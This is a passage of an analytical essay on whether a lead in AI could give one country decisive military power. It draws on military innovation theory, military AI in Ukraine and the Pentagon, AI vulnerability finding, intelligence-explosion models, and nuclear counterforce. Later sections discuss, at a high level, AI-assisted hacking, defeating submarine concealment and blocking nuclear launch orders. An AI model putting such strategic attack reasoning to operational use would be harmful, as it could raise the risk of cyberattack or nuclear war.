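Carriers required money and reorganisation. Navies had to accept that aircraft would replace the big gun as their main weapon, and to build careers, training and tactics around pilots. In Britain, the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the interwar period, which left the navy with few senior officers who had a background in aviation. Japan and the United States kept their carrier aircraft under naval control.

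Suicide bombing costs very little, so it is a useful test of the organisational half of the theory. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age to measure its flexibility, expecting older groups to be more rigid and less likely to adopt the tactic. Critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international security, object that age is the wrong measure and size would be better.

Researchers can easily call an organisation rigid after it has failed to adopt an innovation, so they can test Horowitz's theory only if they measure flexibility beforehand. The theory would be wrong if organisations that scored as rigid adopted disruptive innovations as quickly as flexible ones with similar budgets.

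Japan's F-2 fighter of the 1990s fits Horowitz's argument less well, because Japan's difficulty lay in making the aircraft, which he treats as the easier part. Japan was rich, led the world in many areas of high technology and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. It based the F-2 on the American F-16, but the result was no better than the original and at least twice as expensive. Neither a lack of money nor military conservatism seems to explain this failure.

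### Whether complex weapons are harder to copy

Andrea and Mauro Gilli use the F-2 to argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to imitate. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, while the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Every added part can interfere with the others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

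A country that steals a design still needs factories, laboratories and skilled workers good enough to use it. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools weren't precise enough to make them. The country also needs know-how that nobody has written down. The United States lost the ability to make a nuclear warhead material codenamed Fogbank after most of the staff who had made it in the 1980s had retired or left. Recovering the method took ten years and more than $90 million.

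Gilli and Gilli test this argument on two rising powers. In 1906 Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its naval leadership ignored intelligence about Britain's new battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*. Germany still copied the design within three to five years. China started work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, with far more money, foreign investment and stolen data than Germany had. Twenty years later its J-20 was still inferior to the American F-22.

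Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019) that a determined government cannot always catch up, contrary to what some political scientists assume. He gave the example of China, which had worked on aircraft engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but whose most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

In The Diplomat (2019), Robert Farley objected that the *Dreadnought* mostly recombined existing technology, so it was easy to copy even in its own day. He also noted that China had done better with precision weapons than with stealth. Export controls, patents and arms treaties slow imitation too. The Gillis' comparison cannot show how much of China's delay came from these and how much from complexity, because a battleship of 1906 and a stealth fighter of 2018 differ in almost every way.

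Their argument would fail if a country that started well behind used stolen designs to field a weapon as capable as, say, the F-22 within a few years. No country had done so by 2018. In December 2024 China flew two new tailless combat aircraft that looked like stealth designs, but photographs reveal little about their engines, coatings or software.

Cheap drones are the strongest case against them. In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate about drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", because drones were vulnerable to simple countermeasures and needed communications that most countries lacked. Since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have used millions of drones. Gilli was right about the countermeasures, and both armies lose large numbers of drones to jamming, but he did not foresee that drones could become cheap enough for an army to afford losing most of them.

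A rival may also not need to copy the best weapon. Gady noted that a long-range anti-ship missile costs from a few hundred thousand dollars to a little over a million, while the newest American carrier cost more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli replied that China is building carriers too, so it evidently doesn't think missiles are enough. But researchers at the Belfer Center (2021) argued that the era of American military dominance had passed, and China had reached that point without an equal of the F-22.

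The Gillis' argument applies unevenly to AI. Complexity gives little protection against the theft of a finished model. But fitting AI into aircraft, radios and command systems takes experience, so the argument is much stronger there. A lead in using AI for war could therefore outlast a lead in AI models.

### Diffusion and the example of electricity

Jeffrey Ding bases his argument about diffusion on economic history. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied which countries gained most from each of three industrial revolutions and compared two explanations. One is that the winner dominates the most important new industries. The other, which he favours, is that the winner spreads a general-purpose technology throughout its economy faster than its rivals.

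Ding argues that in the first industrial revolution, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics and engineers who could put machines to use in many trades. In the second, Germany led in chemicals and in much of electrical engineering, while the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts more widely and overtook Britain as the leading economy. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. But the United States trained more software engineers, used computers more widely and stayed ahead.

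A lead in one industry can still have a large military effect. Before the First World War, German chemists learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. When Britain's blockade cut off the imported nitrates Germany needed for explosives, this process let Germany keep fighting. Ding can reply that Germany lost, and that his theory concerns decades of economic growth. The theory would be in doubt if a country had risen to economic leadership by dominating a new industry while its rival made wider use of the main technology of the day.

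Ding and Dafoe extend this argument to armed forces. They expect a general-purpose technology to improve many military activities a little and to raise the output of weapons factories, though it should take decades to do either on a large scale. A country with a strong civilian industry in the technology should benefit most, because most of the engineers and suppliers are in civilian industry.

Electricity fits the first two expectations well. Armies and navies used it for searchlights, telegraphs, radio and aiming guns. Factories gained at least as much. Electric motors' share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from less than 5 per cent in 1899 to 55 per cent in 1919, which helped make mass production possible. Britain had 154 military aircraft when war broke out in 1914, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end of the war.

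Even the keenest users took a long time to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless sets by 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914. The German air force lacked a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The United States Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because captains disliked receiving orders from the shore.

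Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test whether civilian industry matters. The Russian army had tried hard to electrify, paying for research, training scientists and buying more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical company and relied on imported parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans listened to unencrypted Russian radio messages, learned where the armies were going, and took 100,000 prisoners.

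Russia was also poorer than Britain, so it might have been slow to adopt any technology. Ding and Dafoe therefore checked submarines, which appeared in the same years but depended much less on a broad industry. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes were as good as foreign ones. This is a clever control, though building 18 good submarines takes far fewer skilled people than equipping an army with telephones.

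Japan is stronger evidence against Ding and Dafoe's argument than Russia is for it. Japan's electrical industry was small, but in 1905 its navy used wireless to find and track the Russian fleet before destroying it at Tsushima. Ding and Dafoe would answer that one successful use is not a general transformation, and they say much the same about Russia's excellent electric mines. They also admit that a single case has limited value. Their argument would be weaker if a country with a weak AI industry adopted AI throughout its forces as quickly as the leaders did.

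If AI follows the timetable of electricity, its largest military effects would not arrive until around the 2050s, about 40 years after the advances of the early 2010s. The 2021 paper that made this estimate also notes some evidence that such delays have become shorter, and AI has improved a good deal since then. Even so, a lead of months in building models would be small compared with the time armed forces take to learn to use them.

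### What armed forces have done with AI

Military use of AI has spread quickly for a few tasks, including choosing targets. The American Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and helps officers decide what to strike. By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 users in the American forces, according to the director of the agency that analyses military satellite images. The Pentagon had by then raised the limit on the contract to almost $1.3 billion. NATO bought a version the same year.

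Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that an American corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work that had occupied more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But this comparison measures how efficiently an army picks targets, and the corps was not fighting an enemy who was hiding or jamming its communications.

Combat in Ukraine has provided better evidence. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot in the last stretch of an attack, so Ukrainian companies have added software that keeps the drone locked on its target without a pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that this guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The front line still moved slowly despite the reported improvement. The figures are wartime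 estimates with no controlled comparison, and they apply to one step of one kind of attack.

Ukraine also complicates the argument about industrial strength. It has no leading AI developer and imports its chips, yet it put AI into combat sooner than many richer countries. But it had a large workforce of ordinary software engineers before the war, which Ding and Dafoe say matters more to an army than star researchers do. Horowitz would add that an army fighting for survival has little patience with officers who resist change.

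Large institutions at peace have found adoption harder. In 2023 the Pentagon launched an initiative called Replicator to field thousands of autonomous drones by August 2025. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that the initiative had delivered hundreds. It had problems that a better language model would not have solved: some drones were unreliable, others were too expensive or slow to make in quantity, and the Pentagon had trouble finding software that could control drones from different companies.

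In December 2025 the Pentagon offered a version of Google's Gemini to about three million military and civilian staff, though access does not mean that they use it well. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic two months later showed the dependence on civilian industry that Ding and Dafoe describe. By contrast, no supplier in 1945 could have set conditions on how the government used the atomic bomb.

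### A short lead in hacking

An AI lead should add to military power fastest in cyberattack, since the work is done in software and needs no new ships or aircraft. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

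Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim of this programme, Project Glasswing, was to let them repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Anthropic model two versions before.

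Repairs to open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse, went much more slowly. Volunteers maintain a lot of it, and they have to check each report, write a fix and release it. The table compares Anthropic's counts for this software in May with those that Anthropic (2026) published in November. Coopersmith (2026) passed on some of the May counts to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

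| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed more than 500 flaws in a little over five months, but the number waiting for a fix tripled. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The company's figures probably leave out some fixes, and more than half of the November reports went out without an independent check, so they may include false alarms. Users are also unprotected until they install a fix.

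Companies repairing their own code did better, because they could find flaws, fix them and release the fixes without waiting for volunteers. In three weeks, business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that anyone could buy. An organisation with enough programmers and an ordinary model could therefore improve its security faster than a short-staffed one with the best model. This is close to what Horowitz and Ding would predict.

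Other American companies caught up quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. At the end of April the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done the same, though Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulations. By June Anthropic was supplying customers with newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

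Chinese developers took longer. Epoch AI measured how far GLM-5.3 lagged in hacking in October, and the result suggests that the model had reached the level of that spring's leading models, though it does not prove that GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos Preview. Defenders had perhaps half a year before a model of roughly that class was free to download, and most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known fix.

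A government that used such a lead to attack would avoid the slowest step, because it would need only a few unrepaired flaws. Its advantage would be greatest before defenders got similar tools. It would still have to get into particular networks, learn how they worked and have forces ready to exploit the damage. Its stock of secret flaws would also shrink as others found them. The security firm VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public findings and found 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

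## Whether a lead in AI could grow until rivals cannot answer it

AI models already do much of the work of building their successors, which an atomic bomb could not do. This is the best reason to think that leads in AI will not behave like earlier ones. If AI research speeds up enough, a country that stays only seven months ahead could end up with systems far beyond its rival's.

### A decisive advantage without a sudden leap

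The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, in *Superintelligence* (2014). On his account, much depends on whether the leader can get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence before the next project begins the same transition. A lead of a few months would be enough if the transition took weeks, but probably not if it took decades.

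Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one AI project might gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI improved more slowly. He accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance of such an advantage at 30 per cent or more.

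His evidence was that military technology has sometimes changed so fast that the strongest country could have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance against the world of 1910. No country was ever 30 years ahead of all the others, but if technology advanced 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage. Aschenbrenner later made a similar conversion.

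Kokotajlo thought an AI company could keep such a lead because it leaks less than a whole economy. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He imagined an AI project whose lead narrowed to six months, which he said would be equal to 15 to 150 years of progress at the old pace. But his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he thought necessary.

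### The arithmetic of a growing lead

Suppose that a leader's capability doubles every d months and a rival follows the same path L months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of:

gap = 2^(L/d)

A lag of seven months is towards the upper end of the 2026 estimates. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the longest tasks, in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If it doubles every four months, a leader seven months ahead can complete tasks 3.4 times as long as its rival can, such as 34-hour tasks when the rival is limited to about 10 hours. If it doubled every month, the same lead would let the leader complete tasks 128 times as long.

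This calculation assumes that the lag stays at seven months while everything speeds up. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument because he had overlooked a reason the lag might shrink. He compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from discoveries that everyone can use, the effect is more like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the second car ends up much less than three seconds behind.

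The table shows both cases for a rival that starts seven months behind. In the shared case, each advance multiplies both sides' capability by the same factor.

| Doubling time | Gap if the rival stays 7 months behind | Lag if both sides share every advance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.4 times | 7 months |
| 2 months | 11 times | 3.5 months |
| 1 month | 128 times | 1.75 months |

Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader makes only a small share of the world's discoveries, keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. This is also a problem for Aschenbrenner, because his conversion works only if the lead survives the speed-up. Kokotajlo nevertheless thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage.

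Automated research could make sharing less common, because a rival cannot study or distil a model that a company uses only internally. The two sides may also follow different curves of progress, because a rival with fewer chips can run fewer automated researchers.

Performance on a test is also different from power. A model that can handle tasks 128 times as long does not give its owner 128 times as many ships, or the will to use them. The United States settled for a defensive policy in the 1950s despite its large lead in nuclear weapons. In RAND's related concept of "decisive economic advantage", an early lead in AGI becomes lasting only through wide use and reinvestment, which take longer than training a model.

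### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI does a fast-growing share of their work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

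These figures measure how much companies use AI, and they could all rise without new models arriving sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. By November METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this to a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which is less than a doubling and so compatible with Anthropic's finding.

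Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors. The blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance at somewhat under 50 per cent and complains that some people are overreacting. The forecasts changed a lot because of one estimate, which has a wide range and concerns a single company. Even if the estimate is right, a speed-up of 1.7 times is well short of the fourfold speed-up needed to cut a doubling time from four months to one.

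### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

AI can speed up research for a while and then run out of easy improvements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when the acceleration would continue without any extra people or chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms, but new ideas also tend to get harder to find. In their model the loop sustains itself if:

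return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The paper estimates the return to research at about 1 and the effect of algorithms on capability, measured on Epoch AI's index, at about 6.5. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive, or 9 per cent more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' claim is too high, so the true figure is probably further below the threshold. They also think each point is becoming more valuable than the last, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

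The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. That estimate would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which Anthropic's engineers would already have passed if their claim was right.

A self-sustaining acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become superb at coding, mathematics and other tasks that a computer can check quickly, while improving slowly at messier work. That would help with hacking much more than with running a war. The acceleration could also stall if one part of the problem is hard to improve. If a piece of software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for instance, further research can at most double its efficiency.

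Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimate that once AI can match expert researchers, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that such AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

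They then model AI doing all AI research. Each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. A rival that followed the same curve seven months behind would start with software about a third as good as the leader's, and after those 17 months its software would be about one-seventieth as good. An ordinary lag would produce a huge gap, but a much smaller one than the simple formula would give at the final pace, because the leader would have moved more slowly for part of the seven months.

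There are good reasons to doubt this curve. It leaves out shortages of chips and data. A training run can take three months or more, so doublings every few weeks would have to come mostly from improving existing models. The curve also depends on how fast research gets harder, a rate inferred from three areas of AI research. In two of them, the plausible range includes rates at which progress would fade.

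Taken literally, the model also implies that a rival with a tenth of the computing power would progress at about 1/25 of the leader's pace, because it assumes that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the warning in the paper that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The 1/25 figure is not credible, partly because the rival could copy the leader, but it does suggest that full automation would make China's shortage of chips a much greater disadvantage than it has been so far.

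Outsiders might not know when an intelligence explosion had begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that AI progress can become self-amplifying before it visibly speeds up, and that it can also be fast without being self-amplifying. A government watching its rival's new models could therefore react too late or raise a false alarm. In 1949 the United States detected the Soviet bomb test with aircraft that collected radioactive particles, and some senior officials still refused to believe the Soviets had a bomb. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute points out that nothing comparable will detect the first superintelligence.

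### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A large lead in AI would not be decisive against a country that could still destroy the leading country's cities. Nuclear powers put some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers so that they can retaliate after an attack. To prevent retaliation, the leading country would have to destroy those weapons, stop the order to fire from reaching them, or shoot down the missiles.

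Better sensors and AI might make the weapons much easier to find. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that AI could detect a submarine from its wake or from tiny changes in water temperature, and track mobile launchers continuously. But AI would also help the side hiding the weapons, which could use it to put fake objects into satellite images or steer many underwater drones that imitate a submarine. In Ukraine, both armies already use decoys that look like real equipment to cameras, radar and heat sensors. The essay predicts that any decisive lead in this contest will be brief and hard to judge at the time.

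This argument is strongest when the two sides have similar AI. If the leader's AI were far better, it might see through the rival's decoys, and the rival might not know that its submarines were visible. But the side hiding its weapons has a large advantage, because only a few need to survive. Suppose a country has 200 separate launchers and an attacker has a 98 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average four would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be less than 2 per cent. For an even chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need a success rate of nearly 99.7 per cent against each.

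That example treats the odds of destroying each launcher as independent. But one discovery might expose every submarine of the same type, which would make the attacker's chances much better than these figures. Still, the attacker could never test the whole plan without starting a nuclear war. A president would have to trust an AI's assurance that it had found everything, and a mistake could lead to the destruction of several cities.

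### Command systems and missile defence

The leader could also try to hack the systems that carry the order to fire. American nuclear command and control consists of more than 250 systems on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and each could have flaws. If an attacker could silently block every launch order, surviving submarines could not be ordered to retaliate, however many there were.

A failed disarming attack could trigger the launch it was meant to prevent. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, the "dead hand" system, which passes authority to fire down the chain of command if a nuclear attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch automatically and immediately if a hostile attack endangered its command system. Other countries could adopt similar arrangements if they feared AI-assisted hacking. This would make a disarming attack less attractive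 but accidental war more likely.

Missile defence would help most in combination with the other methods, because stopping four missiles is much easier than stopping 200. But it needs the most hardware, and someone would first have to build the robot factories that Aschenbrenner expects to make the interceptors. Chan and colleagues warn that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much overall, since experiments and new supply chains for specialised materials take time. Even the atomic bomb did not go into mass production until more than three and a half years after Trinity.

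Building time might not cancel the leader's advantage, because the rival would have to build too. If both sides took two years to build a missile defence, the side that finished its design seven months earlier would also have the defence seven months earlier. However, the rival would see the factories going up and could respond with something cheaper, such as more decoys or missiles, or try to sabotage the project. The two sides might also build at different speeds. China adds much more electricity capacity each year than the United States does, so it could start seven months later and still finish first.
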